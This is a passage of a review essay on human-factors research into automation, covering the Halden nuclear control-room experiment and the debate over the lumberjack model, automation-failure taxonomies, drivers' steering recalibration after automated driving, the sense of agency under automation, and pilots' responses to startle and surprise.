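Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation). They agreed that the 2014 analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings and welcomed the attempt to include them. But they gave five reasons why they thought the experiment could not support the claim that their model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

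Their main objection was that the plant had failed but the automation had not. A proper test would have the procedure system stop working mid-task, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a dangerous state. A system that helps people manage faults and keeps working might well help them more at higher levels of automation, so the lack of harm at Halden would not be surprising.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and later made this objection the subject of a separate paper. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) argues that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, and uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. Much automation depends on sensors, valves and other equipment, and can do harm even when its own software runs as written. The paper therefore proposes a taxonomy. Elementary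 failures are faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. Systemic failures originate in the parts the automation relies on, such as a faulty sensor that supplies false data. Interaction breakdowns come from a poor fit with the operator, such as an operating mode that the display hides. Human and organisational slips form a separate category.

Fifteen commentaries followed in 2024. One classified 93 failures from experiments on driving automation and found that only two studies had used systemic failures. Others wanted a broader scheme. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* would place failures within a system of many people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson replied in a rejoinder that a definition wide enough to cover every bad outcome would be too vague to test. The two had aimed to give experimenters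 more realistic failures to simulate.

The most hostile commentary defended the lumberjack model at length but conceded that the stuck valve is representative of many real automation failures. The Halden result counts against the model on the wider definition. A defender can dismiss the result by insisting on the narrow definition, but the model then doesn't cover a large class of events that designers worry about.

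The same commentary also pointed out that nobody had shown that operators respond differently to different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this was an open question and said their current nuclear experiments were testing whether systemic failures are particularly difficult for operators. The kind of failure may matter because a procedure system that stops at a step it cannot complete gives the crew a clue that something is wrong, whereas one that carries on with a false reading does not. If loss of awareness does harm by delaying the discovery of a fault, the Halden scenario may have been a mild test.

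### Whether the crews' awareness really rose

Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers scored each rating by whether it matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, so the questionnaire would partly measure general knowledge of the plant. The hostile commentary added that operators answered at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened.

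In the rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson said they had avoided the standard method of freezing the simulator and asking questions because it interrupts the work, which is a serious drawback in a realistic scenario. An earlier Halden measure had tracked whether operators looked at the important parts of the displays. In two studies its scores correlated with those from a freezing method at −0.52 and −0.53, though the rejoinder does not explain the minus sign. The eye-tracking measure took too much labour to score, so the researchers wrote the questionnaire to capture some of the same thing with less work. They also said that the stuck valve recurred throughout each scenario, so operators did not have to recall an isolated event.

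This explains the choice but does not validate the questionnaire, because the correlations are for the eye-tracking measure. Skraaning and Jamieson's complaint of a double standard is stronger. The 2014 meta-analysis counted operators' failure to notice an automation error as an indirect sign of lost situation awareness, which mixes awareness with performance, whereas Wickens and colleagues now asked for a direct measure of what operators knew. Wickens and colleagues' objection still weakens the claim that awareness rose, but it does less to defend the model, since nobody has produced evidence that the crews' awareness fell.

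### The missing effects

The experiment used only eight crews, and Wickens and colleagues argued that it may have lacked the statistical power to detect a real drop in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance. They then added equivalent data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The differences were still far from significant (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). This reasonably answers the objection, though the analysis could still have missed a smaller effect.

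Every scenario contained a stuck valve, so after the first one a crew had reason to expect another, and more data of the same kind would not fix this problem. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that crews did not simply learn the answer, since some never found the block valve and others found it late. But a crew could expect a fault without knowing how to fix it. This matters because the lumberjack model depends on operators relaxing after a long period without faults, and laboratory research suggests that people often miss the first failure and detect later ones better. A fairer test would compare crews on one rare failure each, which would need far more crews than most simulator programmes can recruit.

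Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. That objection holds for a test of the whole model, but few people dispute that automation helps in routine work. The dispute is over whether more automation makes the handling of failures worse, and comparing failures across the four conditions is enough to test that.

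The operators' own opinions fit the model best. As automation increased, they reported significantly more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the system. Wickens and colleagues accused Jamieson and Skraaning of giving too little weight to data that did not suit their argument. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lumberjack model makes no prediction about how operators feel, and that unfamiliar technology or a dislike of automation might explain the ratings. But the model does predict that operators will be out of the loop, so their reports of this are relevant evidence. The reports may also matter to designers, because operators who feel shut out may work around a system or switch it off.

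### Other evidence from professionals

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six experienced signallers from a large London signal box on a training simulator. The signallers either set every route by hand, used fixed automatic routes, or let a program set routes from the timetable and resolve conflicts between trains. After 15 minutes the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station, a disruption the program could not be relied on to handle well.

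Average performance scores rose with automation, from 75 per cent by hand to 82 per cent at the middle level and 85 per cent at the highest. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and their ratings fell as automation increased, both before and after the closure. The closure raised the ratings by nearly two points under the highest automation and by about one point under the other two arrangements. Signallers using the highest automation spent about six minutes on average sitting back and watching, compared with less than half a minute when they worked by hand.

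These results support the model's account of routine work, and the steep rise in workload resembles what one would expect of people coming back into the loop. But the scores covered each half-hour as a whole, so they do not show how well signallers handled the disruption. The study also did not measure situation awareness, because no validated measure existed for signalling. More recently, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examined effects on workload and trust, neither of which shows how operators recover from failures.

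It is also unclear how much the difference between students and experts matters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then used formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to validate the findings further. Those experiments did not compare degrees of automation, but they suggest that results from novices sometimes carry over to experts. Someone who rejects the 2014 findings because the participants were students needs to explain why expertise would change this effect.

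Researchers may not even be able to rank real systems by degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning describe an attempt to check how experts had classified six realistic nuclear scenarios from 1998, using the number of automatic devices involved, how long each was active and how often operators replaced them. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. In aviation, several airlines dropped policies that defined fixed levels of automation after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that cannot be ranked on a single scale. If two plants cannot be ranked, researchers cannot use the lumberjack model to predict which will cope better with a failure. The Halden procedure experiment avoids this problem only because its four conditions automated the same task to different degrees.

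### Why a failed prediction does not identify the missing cause

If a larger experiment, with a rare failure and a better measure of awareness, confirmed that automation does not harm expert crews, it would not show why the functional model's forecast was wrong. The reason could be that the model leaves out the body, emotion or other people. It could also be a mistaken assumption about how to rank automation, what counts as a failure, how to measure awareness or how far experts resemble students.

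The functional model could also explain the Halden result. A machine that takes over some steps frees attention, which an operator with little else to do can give to the plant. In some laboratory experiments the gain disappears when people have competing tasks. Clear displays can also reduce the harm from automation, and licensed operators know far more about their plant than a student knows about a laboratory task. These explanations use only attention, memory and knowledge. Skraaning and Jamieson object, with some justice, that the lumberjack model makes a universal prediction and that its defenders cannot keep adding exceptions after the results arrive. They suggest either producing supporting results in realistic settings or modifying the model. A modified version could still describe the operator as a set of mental functions.

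Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concepts are at fault and that collecting more data on levels of automation will not help. They do not propose embodiment or emotion as replacements, and they warn against "nuevo-folk models" that focus too narrowly on a single construct, such as trust or teamwork. They prefer to build knowledge from prototypes and realistic simulator studies.

The Halden experiment did not vary the operators' bodily state, emotions or relations with colleagues, so it cannot show how any of these affects performance. Crew members may have kept one another informed, which would explain why automation did not harm their handling of failures. Participants at EDF, however, worked alone, and automation did not harm their handling of failures either. The EDF experiment was small and may have missed an effect, but this kind of comparison could test the explanation. To attribute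 a result to a factor the functional model omits, an experimenter has to vary that factor while keeping the automation the same, for instance by giving operators the same failure when rested and when exhausted. A model that includes the factor must then predict the results better than a functional model that allows tired people more time.

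## Experiments on bodily skill and the feeling of control

Steering experiments come close to isolating the body's contribution, because researchers can change how a car responds to the driver's hands without changing the rest of the task. Other researchers have studied whether people feel in control of an automated machine and whether that feeling matters.

### How steering stays calibrated

A driver entering a bend converts what they see into a movement of the wheel. The right movement depends on the car's speed, the grip of the road and how tired the driver's arms are. Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, call this conversion a perceptual-motor mapping. Drivers update it without effort while steering, because each small correction shows them how the car responds. When they are only supervising, they make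 no corrections and so don't get this feedback. They might hand over control in slow traffic and take it back at motorway speed, with their steering still calibrated for slow traffic.

This problem differs from lost situation awareness, because a driver could read the speed off the dashboard, know exactly what the traffic was doing, and still turn the wheel too far.

### A real car with altered steering

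In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016), Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested the idea on a closed course at Stanford University. Their experimental car had motors in place of a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so software could set the steering ratio, which is the number of degrees a driver must turn the steering wheel to turn the road wheels by one degree. The researchers changed it from a normal 15:1 to 2:1, so a 12-degree turn of the steering wheel moved the road wheels as far as a 90-degree turn had before.

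The switch stood in for a change of speed. In a steady turn, the car's rate of rotation *r* depends on the steering wheel angle *δ* as follows:

r / δ = U / (N × (L + K × U²))

Here U is the speed, N the steering ratio, L the distance between the axles, and K a measure of how far the car tends to run wide in corners. If K is zero, dividing N by 7.5 has the same effect as multiplying U by 7.5, which would take the car from about 14 to about 108 km/h. Most production cars run slightly wide, so their steering sensitivity rises less steeply with speed. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the change in sensitivity a driver would experience when joining a motorway.

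*Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (Russell, 2015) gives the fullest account of the steering-ratio experiment. Ten drivers aged 23 to 64 steered down a lane of traffic cones while the car held its speed at 8 metres a second. Near the end of the lane a light signalled left or right, and the driver changed lanes and stopped in a gate. The car then steered itself back to the start while the driver controlled the speed. Each driver did four runs at a steering ratio of 15:1, ten at 2:1 and six more at 15:1. The experimenters announced both changes in ratio beforehand.

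On their first run at 2:1, Russell's drivers reversed the wheel more often than normal and steered faster, and their steering peaked too soon after the light. The car's rotation also became about 400 per cent jerkier. Drivers improved quickly at first and then more slowly. By the tenth run, none of these four measures differed significantly from normal, although two of the averages had not quite returned to normal.

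When the drivers returned to the 15:1 ratio, their steering peaked later than it had at the start (p < 0.0005), the opposite of their earlier error. This after-effect suggests that they had learned a new mapping and now had to unlearn it. The after-effect appeared in only one of the four measures and had disappeared by the sixth run.

The drivers knew the steering would change and could test it on the straight, but they still steered differently. Ilana Nisky, one of the researchers, explained that motor control adapts through experience, whatever the person consciously knows (Kubota, 2016, Stanford News). An obvious design remedy for an operator who lacks information is a better display, but a message that the steering had become more sensitive would have given these drivers no new information. Russell had no group of uninformed drivers, however, so it is unknown how much worse the drivers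 in the study would have done without the warning.

Some changes to the feel of a car cause little trouble. Russell simulated a power-steering failure for twelve other drivers, roughly doubling the force they needed to steer. Jerkiness rose by only about 10 per cent, and the drivers' steering movements did not change significantly. Russell concluded that people steer more by the angle of the wheel than by the force on it. She suggested that the drivers had stiffened their arms to cope, but she did not measure muscle activity.

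The researchers also had no comparison group who steered the car back by hand between runs, so the experiment shows only that people need practice with a car that responds differently. Automation matters because it lets the response change while the driver is not steering. The practical harm was modest, since none of the drivers missed the turn. But the task was a single lane change at 29 km/h, with no other traffic and no surprises.

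### Whether watching is enough

Russell's drivers could not have detected the new ratio until they touched the wheel. Mole and colleagues asked whether drivers can recalibrate just by seeing a car speed up. They used optic flow, the apparent motion of the ground past a moving observer, which people use to judge speed. Earlier experiments had shown that drivers steering by hand turn too sharply when the flow is artificially fast and too little when it is artificially slow.

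Twenty students and staff at the University of Leeds faced a projected road that curved steadily. For 10 to 12 seconds the simulated car steered itself and drifted towards the outside of the bend. At a tone, participants put their hands on the wheel. Two seconds later they took over and had ten seconds to bring the car back to the centre. The car travelled at about 48 km/h throughout. On some trials the researchers rotated the ground texture so that it streamed past 50 per cent faster or slower during automation, manual control, or both.

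False flow during automation did not make drivers steer wrongly once they took over and the flow was correct. It should have if drivers recalibrate by watching. The table gives the difference in road position between trials with fast and slow flow. Positive numbers are differences in the expected direction.

| When the flow was false | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| During manual control only | 2.6 to 16.6 cm |
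| During both periods | 3.5 to 18 cm |
| During automation only | −7.5 to 2.2 cm |

Mole and colleagues infer that drivers did not recalibrate while the car steered itself. Drivers might instead have recalibrated to the false flow and then corrected themselves within milliseconds of taking over, but Mole and colleagues think this unlikely because steering errors from false flow take a few seconds to build up. Their reading is reasonable, and the narrow interval makes a large hidden effect improbable. However, it is based on drivers making no mistake, and the errors at stake are around ten centimetres on a road three metres wide.

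The simulator also did not move. In a real car, people feel acceleration through the inner ear and the seat, and in a bend they feel a sideways force that grows with the square of the speed. An experiment without these sensations cannot show whether they would help a supervising driver recalibrate. It may also make steering after takeover look worse than it would be on the road, because drivers have to correct the car without feeling it respond. Russell's drivers felt the car respond, but her car never went faster than 8 metres a second. Neither team tested people in a real car that sped up while steering itself, although both were concerned about that case.

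### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

Supervision might disrupt the link between eyes and hands in other ways. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with a real car inside a moving dome for *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. Forty-eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses. They drove on simulated urban roads at 30 mph, by day and after dark, sometimes manually and sometimes with their hands off the wheel. The researchers told them that the automation would not respond to hazards.

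Drivers first looked at a hazard about equally early in both modes, except when a pedestrian approached from the left and then stopped at the kerb, where they looked about half a second earlier under automation. But they acted later under automation. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering response, measured from when the event became a real hazard, so a negative number means drivers acted before that moment.

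| Hazard | Driving manually | Hands off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph a car travels 9 to 14 metres during those delays. An account based only on attention would not predict the delays, since the drivers had looked in time. One explanation is that drivers act more readily on what they see when they are already steering and using the pedals.

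There are also more ordinary explanations. Hands and feet take time to reach the controls. Lee and colleagues had also instructed participants to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait and see whether the pedestrian would stop. Because the researchers counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a response, some of the early responses in manual driving may have been ordinary lane-keeping. Lee and colleagues cite another recent study, in which drivers reacted faster to unannounced failures with their hands on the wheel than off it. That result supports keeping physical contact with the controls, which is also the basis of haptic shared control, but it does not show how much of the delay came from reaching for the wheel and how much from a loss of coordination.

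Some evidence suggests that drivers look at the road in much the same way when they supervise automated steering as when they steer themselves. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, compared people steering round a simulated track with the same people watching a replay of their own steering. Both times, they picked a point on the road ahead, followed it briefly with their eyes and jumped to the next one. They looked about 2.0 seconds ahead when steering and 2.2 seconds ahead when watching. However, these participants kept their hands on the moving wheel and had little to look at except an empty road. Combined with the optic-flow experiment, the result suggests that looking in the right places does not by itself keep steering calibrated.

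The functional model gets its best support from *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested the memory, attention and coordination of 118 people and analysed how 113 of them responded to a simulated emergency. Each participant read a text for about six minutes while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. Then the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, with two faster cars coming up in the next lane. The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver hit nothing.

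The best statistical model classified about 71 per cent of outcomes correctly. Spatial working memory, the ability to hold locations in mind, was the most important predictor. The next most important were hand-eye coordination, measured by having people track a moving target by hand, and annual mileage. Drivers who were better at suppressing unwanted responses crashed more often, perhaps because they had concentrated too hard on the reading.

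The emphasis on memory partly reflects the scenario. One of the fast cars entered the driver's blind spot after three seconds, so drivers had to remember where it was. A takeover on an icy bend might depend more on coordination. The researchers also compared people who differed in ability and did not disturb anyone's coordination, so their result cannot show that automation had degraded it. But it is evidence against any claim that takeover depends mainly on bodily skill.

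### Motor learning as one more process

A functional modeller can accept nearly all of this and add a process to the model. Russell herself describes adaptation as the driver updating an "internal model" of how the car responds. In the simplest version, a driver's estimate *m* of the car's sensitivity moves towards the true value *g* by a fixed fraction *k* of the error on each run:

new m = m + k × (g − m)

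The error then shrinks by the same proportion with each run. If *k* were 0.3, about 3 per cent of the original error would remain after ten runs. The equation produces the shape of Russell's learning curves, with fast learning at first and slower learning later. It also produces an after-effect, because a driver who has learned the sensitive steering has the wrong estimate when normal steering returns. Researchers are developing more elaborate models. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) bases a computational model of the first seconds after takeover on recordings of how 41 drivers used the wheel and pedals in that period.

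This is a good reply to the claim that functional models cannot capture bodily skill, but a weaker defence of the four-stage model of 2000. If Mole and colleagues are right, *k* is close to zero while the machine steers, so automating the action also stops the driver from updating the conversion of sight into movement. The model treats the two as separate stages, and its checks on workload and situation awareness would not detect that a driver's steering was out of calibration. A modeller can add this dependence, but then perceiving depends on acting, which is the main claim of the stronger version of embodied cognition.

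Both camps would still advise designers to let drivers steer a little, with support, before relying on them to steer well. Mole and colleagues recommend takeover designs of this kind.

### Measuring the feeling of control

Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects. Researchers can ask people to rate it, but people may report what they think they ought to feel. The usual indirect measure relies on an illusion called intentional binding, in which the interval between a voluntary action and its result seems shorter than the interval after a similar involuntary movement. An experimenter has someone press a key, produces an effect after a short delay, and asks how long the delay was. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

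Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied both measures to a simplified flight task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched an aircraft on a navigation display. When another aircraft blocked its path, participants in the least automated condition chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. As automation increased across conditions, the computer took over the choice, then the setting and finally the button press, until the participant only watched. A message reported success or failure 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command.

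As automation increased, participants gave longer estimates of the delay and lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The estimates changed even between conditions in which participants pressed the same button and only the earlier steps differed. This suggests that taking part in a decision affects how people experience its outcome. The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the study as evidence that automation weakens the perceived causal link between an action and its effect.

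The evidence has some weaknesses. The effect was not significant at the shortest delay. In the fully automated condition, participants timed the interval from a light and a sound instead of from their own key press, which made it a different task. The falling ratings are also partly accurate, since these participants did less.

Later experiments have complicated the picture. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and press a key to avoid it. On some trials a computer chose for them. The researchers varied how often the computer was right and whether it displayed its confidence, and analysed data from 34 participants.

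Participants underestimated the delay between key press and sound by 159 milliseconds on average with the least reliable system, compared with 127 with the most reliable. This is usually taken to mean that they felt most in control with the least reliable system. Yet they rated the reliable system as more useful (67 against 45 on average) and had more confidence in the decisions made with it. When participants chose for themselves, they also answered correctly more often in the blocks with the reliable system.

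Vantrepotte and colleagues explain that an unreliable assistant makes people put more effort into the task, and that binding reflects this effort. This is plausible, but it means that binding may not measure a feeling of control at all. Another of their results adds to this doubt. When the computer did not display its confidence, binding was stronger when it imposed the choice than when participants chose freely, which is the reverse of what one would expect from the flight task.

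In *Beyond Task Performance*, Kille, Robens and colleagues (2025) relied on questionnaires instead. In their experiment, 26 people drilled rows of holes at a set angle with a cordless drill attached to a robot arm. The robot either applied no force or pulled the drill towards the right position and angle with light, medium or strong force. Besides agency, the researchers measured flow (absorption in a task that suits one's skill) and embodiment, with items such as "It feels as if the machine is part of my body."

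| Score out of 7 | No guidance | Light | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 3.99 | 5.21 | 4.69 | 3.26 |
| Flow | 4.25 | 5.23 | 5.06 | 4.40 |

Embodiment was also higher with light and medium guidance than with none. Accuracy improved with each increase in support, most clearly in the drilling angle, but people felt the least sense of agency with the most support.

The low score without guidance may be partly due to the drill's weight. The robot carried only half a kilogram of it in that condition but all of it in the other three. Participants may have felt less in control because they were holding up a heavy drill with a robot attached. The weight does not explain the drop from light to strong guidance, because the robot carried all of it in both conditions.

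### Does the feeling change performance?

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, cite experiments in which people paid more attention to events under their own control and remembered them better, and others in which brain signals linked to error monitoring weakened as the sense of agency fell. An operator who feels like a bystander might therefore miss a fault or be slow to step in. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, note that researchers have proposed loss of agency as one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem.

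In the experiments on assistance, though, the feeling of control and performance often diverge. Vantrepotte and colleagues report that Ueda's team found low and medium automation raised both. Beyond about 90 per cent automation, performance kept improving while the sense of agency fell, because people could no longer credit themselves with the success. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game with delayed responses in which players felt more in control when a computer discarded their wrong commands than when it obeyed every command. In cases like these, the feeling of control seems to result from good performance at least as much as it contributes to it. The feeling could also mislead, since a driver whose car quietly corrects every mistake may feel capable of driving without that help.

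The best evidence that the feeling of control helps comes from an experiment by Le Goff and colleagues, which Vantrepotte's team summarises. When a system announced what it was about to do, operators' sense of agency, performance and acceptance of the system improved. But the announcements also let operators prepare for the machine's next action, so the functional model already predicts that they will do better, whatever they feel.

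To test whether feeling in control itself helps people handle automation failures, researchers would have to vary that feeling while keeping people's information and physical involvement the same, and then make the automation fail. Berberian and colleagues left the link between sense of agency and performance to future research, and neither the dot task nor the drilling task included a sudden failure that participants had to recover from. Until someone runs that test, designers have good reason to treat a low sense of agency as a warning that people may dislike a system or stop using it, but much weaker reason to expect that people will handle its failures badly.

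## Experiments on startle, stress and trust

Operators who have to take over without warning may be frightened, confused or both when they most need to think. Aviation researchers have studied this in flight simulators by making the failure unexpected, which the experiments on the feeling of control did not do. Other researchers have studied how feelings affect people earlier, while the automation is still working and they are deciding how far to trust it.

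### Two reactions to a sudden event

Startle is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden stimulus, such as a bang or a lurch. Surprise is the response to events that do not match expectations. Either can occur without the other. A driver may jump at an expected takeover alarm, while a car that quietly stops steering can surprise drivers without making them jump. Both reactions come up in accident investigations, including that of Air France flight 447, but Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, note that they are often hard to tell apart in practice.

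*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes two routes through the brain. The fast one runs through the amygdala, which responds to possible threats, and triggers the startle reflex, in which people blink, tense the muscles of the face and neck, and may briefly freeze. The slower one runs through the cortex, takes about half a second, and either confirms the threat or cancels the alarm. If the threat seems real, heart rate and blood pressure rise and stress hormones enter the blood. A startle disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds.

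In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) explain how surprise affects understanding in terms of "frames", the bundles of knowledge and procedures that people use to interpret a situation. When new information doesn't fit the current frame, people have to find another, which takes deliberate effort. Until they do, they may fail to recall a procedure they know well. Stress makes the search harder, so a startle can prolong a surprise.

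Surprise in this sense concerns expectations, memory and decisions, so it fits the functional model easily. Startle is harder to fit because it starts in the body.

Incident reports suggest that both matter in practice. A keyword search in *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* found mentions of startle or surprise in 2,642 of 38,655 American reports from 2012 to 2022. Loss of control was 2.4 times as common in those reports as in the rest. Fatigue and other physiological factors were the strongest predictors of a mention. But losing control of an aircraft is itself startling, so the reports cannot show which came first.

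### A stall that pilots did not expect

Landman and colleagues tested how 20 airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flight hours, recovered from an aerodynamic stall in a motion simulator. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover. The pilots first learned a recovery procedure from the US aviation regulator and practised eight recoveries.

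Each pilot then met the same stall twice, in varying order. Once, the researchers announced that it would happen as the aircraft crossed a landmark. The other time, they pretended to start a new part of the experiment on illusions of movement, and asked the pilot to climb and notice how it felt. Just before the landmark, they asked for a sickness rating on a scale beside the throttle levers. While the pilot looked away from the instruments, a simulated tailwind and an unannounced change of trim caused the stall.

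A computer program checked four parts of the recovery. The table gives the number of pilots, out of 20, who carried out each one.

| Part of the procedure | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle before using the controls | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 | 6 |
| Pushed down soon enough and for long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
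| Used trim to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Pilots met an average of 2.3 of the four criteria when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. The difference was statistically significant for every criterion, though only narrowly for the third (p = 0.047), and no pilot did better when surprised.

Pilots first responded after 2.0 seconds on average when they expected the stall and after 4.1 seconds when they did not. In the earlier example of an emergency manoeuvre, the designer allowed four seconds for a veto, which would have been too short for many of Landman's surprised pilots. The comparison is rough because, as Landman and colleagues acknowledge, looking at the sickness scale probably delayed these pilots. The distraction may also have affected their recovery steps, so the experiment measures surprise and distraction together. Pilots did remark, however, that the distraction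 was realistic.

Surprise did limited practical harm. Pilots lost about 190 feet more height on average when surprised, but all of them recovered without approaching a critical safety limit. They had also practised little beforehand, as their mediocre scores in the expected stall show, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that full proficiency might protect against surprise.

The pilots' ratings suggest that the experiment tested expectation more than fear. On scales from 0 to 10, surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and startle from 1.2 to 4.3, but anxiety did not rise significantly. Skin conductance, which increases as people sweat, rose more in the unexpected stall than in the expected one, while heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute in both. A functional model that includes expectations can explain most of these results, provided its response times do not come from forewarned pilots.

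### Does startle slow thinking?

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two reactions. They had 26 professional pilots fly a simulated light aircraft alone through eight short scenarios. Six contained an event, such as an engine failure or a lightning strike, and two were normal. The pilots also heard a digit every 2.5 seconds and had to press a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers subtracted each pilot's response time on the runway from their average response time for the ten digits after the event. A larger difference suggests the pilot had less spare mental capacity.

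After each scenario, pilots rated their agreement with statements about startle, such as "It made me physically flinch", and about surprise, on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

delay = a + 0.049 × startle + 0.002 × surprise + scenario + pilot

The delay is in seconds and *a* is a constant. The last two terms account for each scenario's difficulty and each pilot's general speed. Each extra point of startle was associated with a delay 49 milliseconds longer (p = 0.005). Surprise made practically no difference to the delay (p = 0.89), and neither rating predicted how many digits pilots answered correctly.

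Startle and delay are linked across pilots who faced the same event, but not across scenario averages.

| Scenario | Startle (1–5) | Surprise (1–5) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2.76 | 4.01 | 0.46 s |
| Flaps extend on one side only | 2.63 | 4.22 | 0.33 s |
| Cargo shifts towards the tail | 2.58 | 4.09 | 0.33 s |
| False stall alarm | 2.85 | 4.32 | 0.29 s |
| Main display goes black | 2.07 | 3.94 | 0.17 s |
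| Normal take-off | 1.17 | 1.91 | 0.13 s |
| Lightning strike | 3.28 | 3.44 | 0.12 s |
| Normal landing | 1.29 | 1.82 | 0.09 s |

Lightning startled the pilots most but delayed them no more than a normal take-off did. Across the eight scenarios, the correlation between startle and delay was 0.53, which is not significant with so few cases. Surprise correlated significantly with delay (0.72), but the more surprising scenarios were mostly the more startling ones too.

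The three longest delays came from the scenarios in which pilots had to struggle to control the aircraft by hand. Pilots were 330 milliseconds slower after an engine failure than during a normal take-off. Their startle ratings differed by 1.6 points between the two scenarios, which accounts for about 80 milliseconds of the delay by the model's estimate. Nearly all the rest is due to the engine failure itself.

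This is weaker evidence about the body than it first appears, because Chen and colleagues asked pilots about startle instead of measuring it physically. Their questionnaire also combines flinching and a pounding heart with stress and frustration. Pilots filled it in afterwards, so those who had struggled may have remembered the event as more startling. A slow button press may show good judgement, since pilots had been told to put flying first. The researchers did not analyse whether startled pilots flew worse. More experienced pilots slowed down less, but they were also older, and the data cannot separate the effects of age and experience.

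Laboratory results on startle are mixed. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did several cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer. An expected loud noise made them worse at following radio instructions, but an unexpected reversal of the screen's colours did not measurably affect their performance.

Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025), in *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, found almost the opposite. Their 34 participants did mental arithmetic, and in the harder version had to compare each answer with the one from two calculations earlier. In that version they did slightly better after a startling sound than after a control sound. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the sounds caused only moderate stress, which made people try harder. About a third of participants showed no visible startle, and the sounds soon became familiar. In an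 exploratory analysis, people prone to anxiety did worse after the startling sounds, but the sample was too small to give much confidence in this result. If startle can help or harm depending on the threat and the person, a designer cannot simply add 49 milliseconds per point to every response.

### Training for the unexpected

Airlines can try to make surprise less harmful by changing how pilots practise. In 2018 Dutch researchers had 20 airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures in a simulator. Ten knew what was coming and practised the same failure repeatedly. The other ten met the failures in mixed order, with changing winds and timing, and did not know which to expect.

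The test combined a failing engine with a failing rudder, which none of the pilots had practised together. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway. Only two of the others did, and four lost control in the air. The unpredictable group had taken longer to identify the faults during practice. When the researchers instead gave both groups a false airspeed reading, which was unrelated to the practice, the groups did about equally well. The pilots had probably learned how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust more than how to cope with surprise in general. The test came straight after the practice, so it is not known how long the advantage lasts.

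Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) addressed the bodily side of the problem in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*. Twelve airline pilots learned a routine called COOL, in which they were to calm down by taking a deep breath and relaxing their shoulders and hands, observe by calling out the instrument readings, outline the problem, and lead by choosing a plan and following it. Twelve others practised the same failures without the routine. All 24 then flew four scenarios with startling and surprising events.

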